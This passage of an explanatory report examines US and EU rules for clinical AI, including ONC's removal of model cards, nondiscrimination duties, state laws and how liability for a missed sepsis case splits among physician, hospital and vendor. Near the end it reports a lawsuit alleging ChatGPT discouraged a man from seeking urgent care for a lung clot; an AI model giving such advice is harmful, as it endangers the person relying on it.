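| Companies without certified software don't have to provide cards | ONC shouldn't lower its standard to match the least regulated companies |
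| Removing the cards will encourage innovation | Trust in AI helps hospitals adopt it |

ONC said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no evidence that the requirement had led hospitals to test algorithms on local data or remove poor ones, according to Healthcare Dive. These criticisms are fair, since the rule was supposed to change what hospitals did, but ONC published its proposal less than a year after the requirement began, which left little time to study it.

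Low use by clinicians is also fairly weak evidence for removing the cards. A physician deciding whether to treat a patient for sepsis doesn't need a description of the training data. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. A purchasing committee that rejects a bad model after reading its card could protect thousands of patients, even if no physician reads the card.

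There is some evidence from California that hospitals need the information. In 2022 the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were fair, and they generally had little insight into how the models worked. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency important. This shows that respondents want the information, but not that they would use it well. Members of a group that promotes responsible AI are also likely to favor transparency.

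The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. A health record vendor had to publish a model card for its sepsis model, while a competitor that sold a similar model directly to hospitals did not. ONC couldn't easily fix this, because its certification program covers only companies that seek certification. Removing the model card requirement treats both companies equally but leaves hospitals with less information for comparing their models.

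*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that critics warned HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI in certified records. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, said it was still evaluating the final rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

### What vendors must still show

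ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* marked the decision support criterion for revision rather than removal, so certified record software must still support these tools. The Cures Act's limits on gag clauses also remain. But a vendor will no longer need a model card to keep its certification.

Some vendors may keep model cards even without a requirement. In the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), ONC argued that vendors would probably keep a different feature, a list of patients' implanted devices, after the requirement for it ended, because removing it would be expensive and unpopular with customers. The same reasoning applies to the screens that display model cards, but less well to the information on them, because a vendor has to write a new card for each new model and revise it after each update, and a card that still describes the previous version could be worse than no card.

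ONC said the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. FDA can require evidence for software that counts as a device, such as a sepsis alert. For exempt software, it recommends that vendors provide much of the information that was on the model cards. A vendor that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to keep providing that information, but FDA doesn't routinely check whether the descriptions of exempt tools are complete or true.

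Vendors' descriptions can be misleading. California's letter mentions a company that settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024 over allegedly false claims to health care providers about its AI products. Laws against deceptive claims apply when a vendor says something untrue, but they don't usually require it to answer questions it would rather avoid.

*Nonalgorithmic* recommends that hospitals write the 31 source attributes into their purchase contracts and ask vendors for new answers after each update. A large hospital group can probably get these terms. The community health centers that already complain of little bargaining power may not, whereas under HTI-1 they got the model cards without having to negotiate.

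### The nondiscrimination duty

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by health programs that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers rules, learned models and paper checklists.

Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools. A hospital doesn't necessarily have to remove the input. Age, for instance, is a sensible input for a sepsis model, but the hospital might compare how many cases the model misses in younger and older patients.

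The regulation's duties concerning decision support tools remain in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but it left these duties in place.

A hospital that checks only whether tools use race as an input won't find every biased tool. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that many US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It did not use race, but predicted which patients would have high medical costs, on the assumption that they had the greatest needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm recommended too few of them. The general prohibition on discrimination still covers such a tool.

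The California letter argues that hospitals will find it much harder to comply without model cards, because the cards disclosed the use of these inputs and the results of fairness tests. When HHS issued the regulation, it said that whether a hospital had made reasonable efforts would depend partly on its size and resources and on what the vendor had told it. Without the cards, a small hospital may therefore have less information and also find it easier to argue that its efforts were reasonable.

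The nondiscrimination rule also doesn't address general inaccuracy. A sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases in every group treats the groups equally, so the rule gives a hospital no reason to replace it.

### State laws

Some states legally require clinicians to review AI advice. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record if they act within the scope of their license, review the records the AI creates and tell patients they use it. Since January 2026, Texas House Bill 149 has also required health care providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the day treatment begins, with more time in emergencies.

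Illinois passed a stricter law for mental health care in August 2025. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own and requires them to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

These laws prevent a hospital or clinic from leaving decisions entirely to software. They are less useful against automation bias, because a therapist who reads a flawed plan and approves it has complied with the review requirement. Telling patients that AI is being used gives them a chance to ask questions or refuse, but few patients can judge whether its advice is right.

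Older state laws can also apply. In January 2025, California's attorney general issued legal advice listing uses of AI that may be illegal under existing law. One is using generative AI to draft patient notes or medical orders that contain misleading information, including information based on racial stereotypes. The advice doesn't depend on whether the software is a medical device or part of a certified record, so it could cover a chatbot that neither FDA nor ONC has examined.

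### The European Union's approach

European law has no broad equivalent of the US exemption for decision support. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, vendors generally need an outside assessment before they can sell software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, even if a physician can review the software's advice.

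The EU's AI Act classes AI in medical devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds duties for it. The Act does not cover software that follows only rules written by people. European law, unlike the US exemption, therefore distinguishes between the amiodarone reminder and a learned model. Both may be medical devices, but only the learned model has to meet the Act's requirements.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the vendor, which it calls the provider, and the hospital, which it calls the deployer.

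| Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Help users understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Follow the vendor's instructions and give staff the support they need |
| Make it possible to override or stop the system | Monitor the system and suspend its use if it may be dangerous |
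| Build in automatic logs and state the system's accuracy | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Monitor performance after sale and report serious incidents | Report serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities |

Several of these duties address weaknesses in US oversight. The hospital must give someone the authority to overrule the software, and the log requirement would help an analyst trace a fault like hospital A's missing lactate results. The Act also names automation bias, but the Pakistani trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training suggests that awareness of it may not achieve much. The Act does not require hospitals to measure how many errors their clinicians catch, so a European hospital could assign a trained physician to review every recommendation without knowing whether the review works.

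None of the high-risk duties apply yet, and an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The duties for AI in medical devices, which includes most learned decision support, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The duties for uses that the Act lists separately, such as systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

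Even after these dates, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A European hospital could therefore be using a sepsis model in 2030 that has never had to meet these requirements, although the model would have had to pass the assessment for medical devices.

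## How liability is divided between vendor, hospital and physician

When the other checks fail and a patient dies, the family can sue. In the United States, liability rules come mostly from state law, and courts developed most of them before learned models existed. A lawsuit can compensate the family, and the threat of one can prevent errors, but only if the party that would have to pay could have caught them.

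### One death and three possible defendants

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old man comes to an emergency department with weakness, a temperature of 38.2°C and a heart rate of 95. The sepsis software works as designed, giving him a score of 22 and sending no alert because the hospital has set the threshold at 30. The physician sees no alert, writes "sepsis unlikely" and admits him for observation. Five hours later his blood pressure falls and another physician starts antibiotics. The patient dies two days later.

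The family could sue the physician, the hospital and the vendor. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, that its conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this conduct injured the patient (Mello and Guha, 2024, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*).

The third is hard to prove in any sepsis case, because some patients die even with prompt treatment. Suppose 20 of 100 similar patients would die with immediate antibiotics and 30 with a five-hour delay. The delay accounts for 10 of the 30 deaths, or one in three. Courts usually require the family to show that the delay more likely than not caused the death. These figures alone fall short of that, so the family would need evidence about this patient, such as signs that his infection was still at an early, treatable stage. Some states instead compensate families for a lost chance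 of survival, which here is 10 percentage points.

### The claim against the physician

A physician has to act as a reasonably careful physician in the same specialty would in the same situation. Software advice is part of that situation, but following it is not a complete defense.

| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Rarely a claim, because the patient usually gets good care | A strong claim, because the family can point to a warning that the physician dismissed |
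| Advice is wrong | A claim if a careful physician would have noticed the error | Rarely a claim if the physician's own plan was right |

In the invented case, the physician followed wrong advice. The family could argue that the old SIRS checklist would have flagged the patient, since his temperature and heart rate were both above its limits. The physician could reply that the checklist flags many people without an infection, and that colleagues also rely on the model. Expert witnesses would argue about what other emergency physicians would have done.

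Mello and Guha point out that models work better for some groups of patients than for others, which makes it hard to prove that a physician should have distrusted the output for a particular patient. They also expect that failing to use a helpful tool could eventually count as harmful. A physician might then be at risk of liability both for ignoring the model and for trusting it too much.

### What mock jurors decided

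Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have used invented cases to study how jurors might treat AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a radiologist missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the case of a patient with bleeding in the brain.

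| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when AI had found the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right and sympathize more with the radiologist when they learn it isn't.

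The hypothetical sepsis case most resembles the one in which AI also missed the bleed, so the physician might benefit from telling jurors the model's error rate. But the two sides would probably choose different rates, both of them correct. In the Michigan example, 16 of the 812 encounters without an alert involved sepsis. The physician's lawyer could say the model is correct for about 98% of the patients it doesn't flag, while the family's lawyer could say it misses 39% of patients with sepsis (16 of 41).

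A second experiment tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects how people judge liability. All 282 participants read that AI had flagged a scan and that the radiologist had wrongly found no bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already available, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 53% thought so, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

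Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but should lower the risk of liability. The extra reading may not make patients safer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who diagnosed a case before seeing the AI's advice did no better overall than those who saw the advice first. Hospitals could therefore spend time on a step that protects the radiologist more than the patient.

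These experiments all concern radiology, and they are weaker evidence about real trials, in which jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. But physicians may change their behavior just because they expect jurors to punish disagreement with AI. A radiologist who thinks a flagged scan is normal loses little by ordering another test, while the patient has to undergo it and someone has to pay for it. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more defensive medicine.

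### The claim against the hospital

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. Many US physicians are independent contractors, but courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed that the physician worked for it.

The family could also claim that the hospital was negligent in choosing, adjusting or monitoring the model. For example, it may have copied the threshold of 30 from another hospital without checking how many of its own patients with sepsis would score lower. Most US hospitals with predictive models report testing them on their own data, so the family could argue that a careful hospital would do such testing.

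Every alert threshold misses some patients, so a hospital's choice of threshold is harder to challenge in court if the hospital made it carefully. A hospital could reasonably reject a lower threshold because its nurses couldn't answer the extra alerts, and a record of that decision would help its defense.

The family would also have to show that a lower threshold would have made a difference. Suppose physicians at this hospital act promptly on half of its sepsis alerts, and prompt treatment had a one-in-three chance of saving the man. The chance that an alert would have saved him is then about 17%. A hospital whose staff ignore many alerts could therefore cite this in its defense, although the family could call it further evidence of negligence.

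Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. The court treated this as ordinary negligence, not medical malpractice. The difference can matter because many states cap malpractice damages or require an expert's statement before a malpractice suit can proceed. A claim that a hospital failed to update its sepsis model might also count as ordinary negligence, while a claim about the model's threshold could involve enough medical judgment to count as malpractice.

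### The claim against the vendor

The family could claim that the model's design was defective. Mello and Guha report that most states require plaintiffs to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed. The plaintiff usually has to explain how and why the software made an error, not just show that it made one.

Proving a defect is fairly easy when a rule contains the wrong drug code. But even a good sepsis model misses some cases, so one missed case doesn't prove that the model is defective. A family suing the vendor would have a stronger case if researchers had found a specific flaw. For instance, if the vendor had trained the model on billing codes, the family could argue that a published definition of sepsis was a safer choice. They would still have to show that a model trained on that definition would have flagged the patient.

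A court might also reject the claim because product liability rules apply to products, and software is not a physical object. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most US decisions and two influential summaries of injury law suggest that computerized information is not a product. If the court agrees, the family can try to sue for ordinary negligence, but then has to show that the vendor owed the patient a duty.

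A second claim is that the vendor failed to warn users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs and medical devices, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient, because the physician is expected to weigh the risk for each patient. If the vendor had told physicians that the model often misses sepsis in patients like this man, the doctrine would probably protect the vendor. The protection is weaker if the warning reached only the hospital's purchasing staff, because the physician who relied on the score couldn't take the warning into account.

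FDA approval can also block claims under state law. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't use state law to demand more of a device than FDA required when it granted premarket approval, its strictest form of review. Most medical software that FDA reviews gets clearance instead, often because the vendor shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Clearance usually doesn't block such claims. A vendor whose software is exempt from device regulation avoids FDA review but can't use this defense.

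### Lowe v. Cerner

The most detailed decision about clinical software concerns a screen for entering orders. In April 2016 a surgeon in Virginia removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea. At 4:34 p.m. she ordered continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen, but she chose "daily" and "once" in the drop-down menus of the hospital's software, supplied by the vendor Cerner.

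Choosing "once" delayed the start of monitoring until 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The ordering screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change that display. The correct time appeared only in a list of 30 orders, where the surgeon would have had to scroll to see it, and the software let her approve all 30 together. The surgeon found Taylor unresponsive at about 10:30 a.m., with brain damage that monitoring would have prevented.

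His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial court ruled for Cerner without a trial. Yeary (2020) notes that the hospital had configured the software itself and used it for six years before the injury. In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the Fourth Circuit voted 2–1 to send the case back for trial.

The majority held that a jury could find the design defective because it violated industry standards for usable software, even though ONC had certified the product. Lowe also didn't have to rule out mistakes by the surgeon, the nurses or the hospital, because an injury can have several legal causes. To escape liability by blaming someone else, Cerner would have to prove that its own negligence hadn't contributed "in the slightest degree". A physician elsewhere had complained in 2009 that the software delayed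 a patient's medication to the next day, which was enough to put Cerner on notice of the danger. Cerner had a duty to warn the surgeon as well as the hospital that bought the software.

Judge Wilkinson dissented, pointing out that the list had shown the correct time and that nurses had missed a check of Taylor's vital signs. He thought that the family had sued Cerner because it could pay more than Virginia's malpractice law allowed, and that such suits could discourage companies from making products that improve care.

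Lowe's case suggests that the sepsis family could sue the vendor even if the physician was also careless, and that published studies of the model's poor accuracy might serve as notice, as the 2009 complaint did. But the decision isn't binding on later courts and didn't find Cerner liable. The majority applied Virginia's product liability rules without analyzing whether software is a product. Lowe's experts could also point to the screen that misled the surgeon, which is much easier to explain to a jury than a low score from a learned model.

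### Other court decisions

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions, some outside medicine, about physical injuries involving AI or other software. The medical cases fell into three groups: faulty software for managing care, software that physicians consulted when making decisions, and software inside devices such as surgical robots and drug pumps. Few cases concerned AI specifically, and courts generally didn't distinguish AI from other software. A ruling about a simple ordering screen could therefore affect a later case about a language model.

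*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023, is closest to the hypothetical sepsis case. A heart screening program wrongly classified a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The claim against the physicians could go to trial because they allegedly should have questioned the result or reached the right conclusion themselves. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer. The developer's license agreement gave physicians the final decision, and the developer wasn't a health care provider under state law.

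Outside medicine, one court dismissed a design claim because it did not consider an algorithm a product and thought liability for one might violate free speech. But more recently, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot for conversation and role-play, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its answers. Lawyers could use the same distinction for a clinical language model, where a missing safeguard looks like a design defect but bad advice about antibiotics may look more like speech.

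In July 2026, Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lungs (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). The case concerns a consumer product, so even if the court finds that OpenAI owed Winters a duty, vendors of clinical tools could still argue that a physician stands between their software and the patient.

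### How contracts move the loss

A court decides what the family receives, but a contract between the hospital and the vendor can change who pays. In a disclaimer, the vendor denies responsibility, for example by leaving all medical decisions to the physician. A cap limits how much the vendor can owe the hospital. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other.

Suppose the family sues only the hospital and wins $2 million. The hospital pays the vendor $200,000 a year for the model, and 60% of the loss is due to the model's output.

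| Contract | Vendor repays | Hospital's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor disclaims all liability | $0 | $2 million |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital for the model's errors, up to one year's fees | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital for the model's errors, without a cap | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the vendor for all claims | $0 | $2 million, plus the vendor's losses if the family sues it too |

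A low liability cap would keep the vendor's losses small even if its model caused most of the harm, so the contract would give the vendor little reason to improve the model. A contract between two companies generally can't take away a patient's right to sue, but it can still affect the suit, as HeartWise's license agreement did.

Mello and Guha recommend that vendors pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for misuse or poor deployment. They think hospitals can get these terms because many AI developers compete for their business. Small clinics have less bargaining power. The AMA's October 2026 liability framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

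### Medical boards and insurers

State medical boards license and discipline physicians but don't award damages. In 2024 their national federation advised them to hold physicians responsible for using AI appropriately. It said physicians should be able to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's advice, and that failing to apply their own judgment to its output could violate their professional duties. A panelist quoted in Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* said physicians are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" but wanted developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

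Malpractice insurers commonly advise physicians to record why they accepted or rejected AI advice. This is practical when a language model recommends a treatment, but a physician who sees dozens of patients whose sepsis scores are too low to trigger an alert is unlikely to record why they trusted each score.

Insurance may also leave gaps. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard policy forms from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Malpractice insurance is separate, so a physician may still have coverage when a small software company doesn't. A family that wins against an uninsured vendor might collect nothing. The AMA wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough insurance.

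### The European Union's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software and AI as products. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

Under the new directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. It can also be liable for defects caused by an update, or by the lack of a safety update, if this was within its control,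 and it can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

If the man in the invented case had died in Europe, his family might not have to explain how the model calculated its score. But they would still have to persuade the court that the model was probably defective, and a model that misses four in ten cases may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and so not defective. A court would also presume a defect if the model didn't comply with a mandatory safety rule, but the AI Act's duties for most learned decision support don't apply until August 2028. Until then, the family would have to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices.

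The directive could also make some hospitals liable as manufacturers. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can take on the manufacturer's liability, and retraining a model might count as a substantial modification. Hospitals that retrain a model to suit their own patients may therefore want the vendor to take part in the retraining.

Claims that a hospital or physician was careless still depend on each country's law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, through rules on access to evidence and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A family in Europe may therefore find it easier to sue the vendor for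 a defect than the hospital for a badly chosen threshold.

### Who should pay

One way to judge the competing proposals is to ask who could have detected each kind of error.

| Error | Who is best placed to detect it |
|---|---|
| Advice contradicts something in the patient's chart | Physician |
| Threshold is too high for the hospital's patients | Hospital |
| Laboratory results stop reaching the model | Hospital or vendor, depending on who keeps the logs |
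| Training label teaches the model to predict the wrong thing | Vendor |
| A well-tested model misses one of the cases it is expected to miss | Sometimes the physician, sometimes nobody |

Holding the physician liable makes sense when the software's advice contradicts the chart, because the physician examines the patient and can stop bad advice before it does harm. Physicians who would never have to pay might check advice less carefully. Physician liability also gives the family an obvious person to sue, without requiring them to understand the software. But a physician can't tell from one patient that the threshold is wrong or that the model learned from a poor label. Jurors may still blame the physician in those cases. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, quoted by Bettelheim, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

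The AMA wants to shift more of the liability to vendors and hospitals. In November 2026 it called for state and federal laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It thinks an organization that requires physicians to use a product should be responsible for harmful errors that result. One of its arguments is that a physician may be unable to verify the inputs when a system bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results. An earlier AMA brief gave physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

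The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in this outcome, but its argument is sound for errors that only a vendor or hospital can detect. A vendor can compare results from many hospitals and correct every copy of a model at once. The weakness is the phrase "as intended", because if a physician who accepts every recommendation is using the tool as intended, the law would protect the behavior that lets wrong advice through. A narrower law could protect physicians only from errors that a careful review would have missed.

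Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring, because they can't see inside many of the models. But a hospital can count a model's errors without seeing inside it, and only the hospital knows how its staff respond to the alerts. Making the vendor fully liable would give the hospital too little reason to check its alert threshold. It could also discourage vendors from selling useful models, as Judge Wilkinson feared in Lowe's case.

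Shared liability divides the loss according to how much each party contributed to it. In the invented case, a court might assign most of the loss to the hospital if the threshold was untested, or to the vendor if the vendor had hidden poor results. This approach fits the evidence best, but it is expensive because experts have to reconstruct what happened. It also depends on logs of the inputs, score and threshold. Without them, a court can't tell a missing laboratory result from a badly trained model, and the physician's note may be the only clear evidence.

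A no-fault fund would pay families without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States already has one for certain vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. A similar fund for decision support could compensate people harmed by errors that even a good model makes, when no one did anything wrong. Staff might also speak more openly about mistakes.

However, the fund would still have to decide which deaths to cover. Software rarely causes sepsis, so an administrator, like a court, would have to determine whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient. A flat fee would also charge vendors the same amount whether their models were good or poor. The fund could instead charge vendors and hospitals according to how many cases they miss, but a hospital that looks harder for missed cases will find more of them. Without independent audits, the fund would penalize the hospitals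 that monitor their models most carefully.
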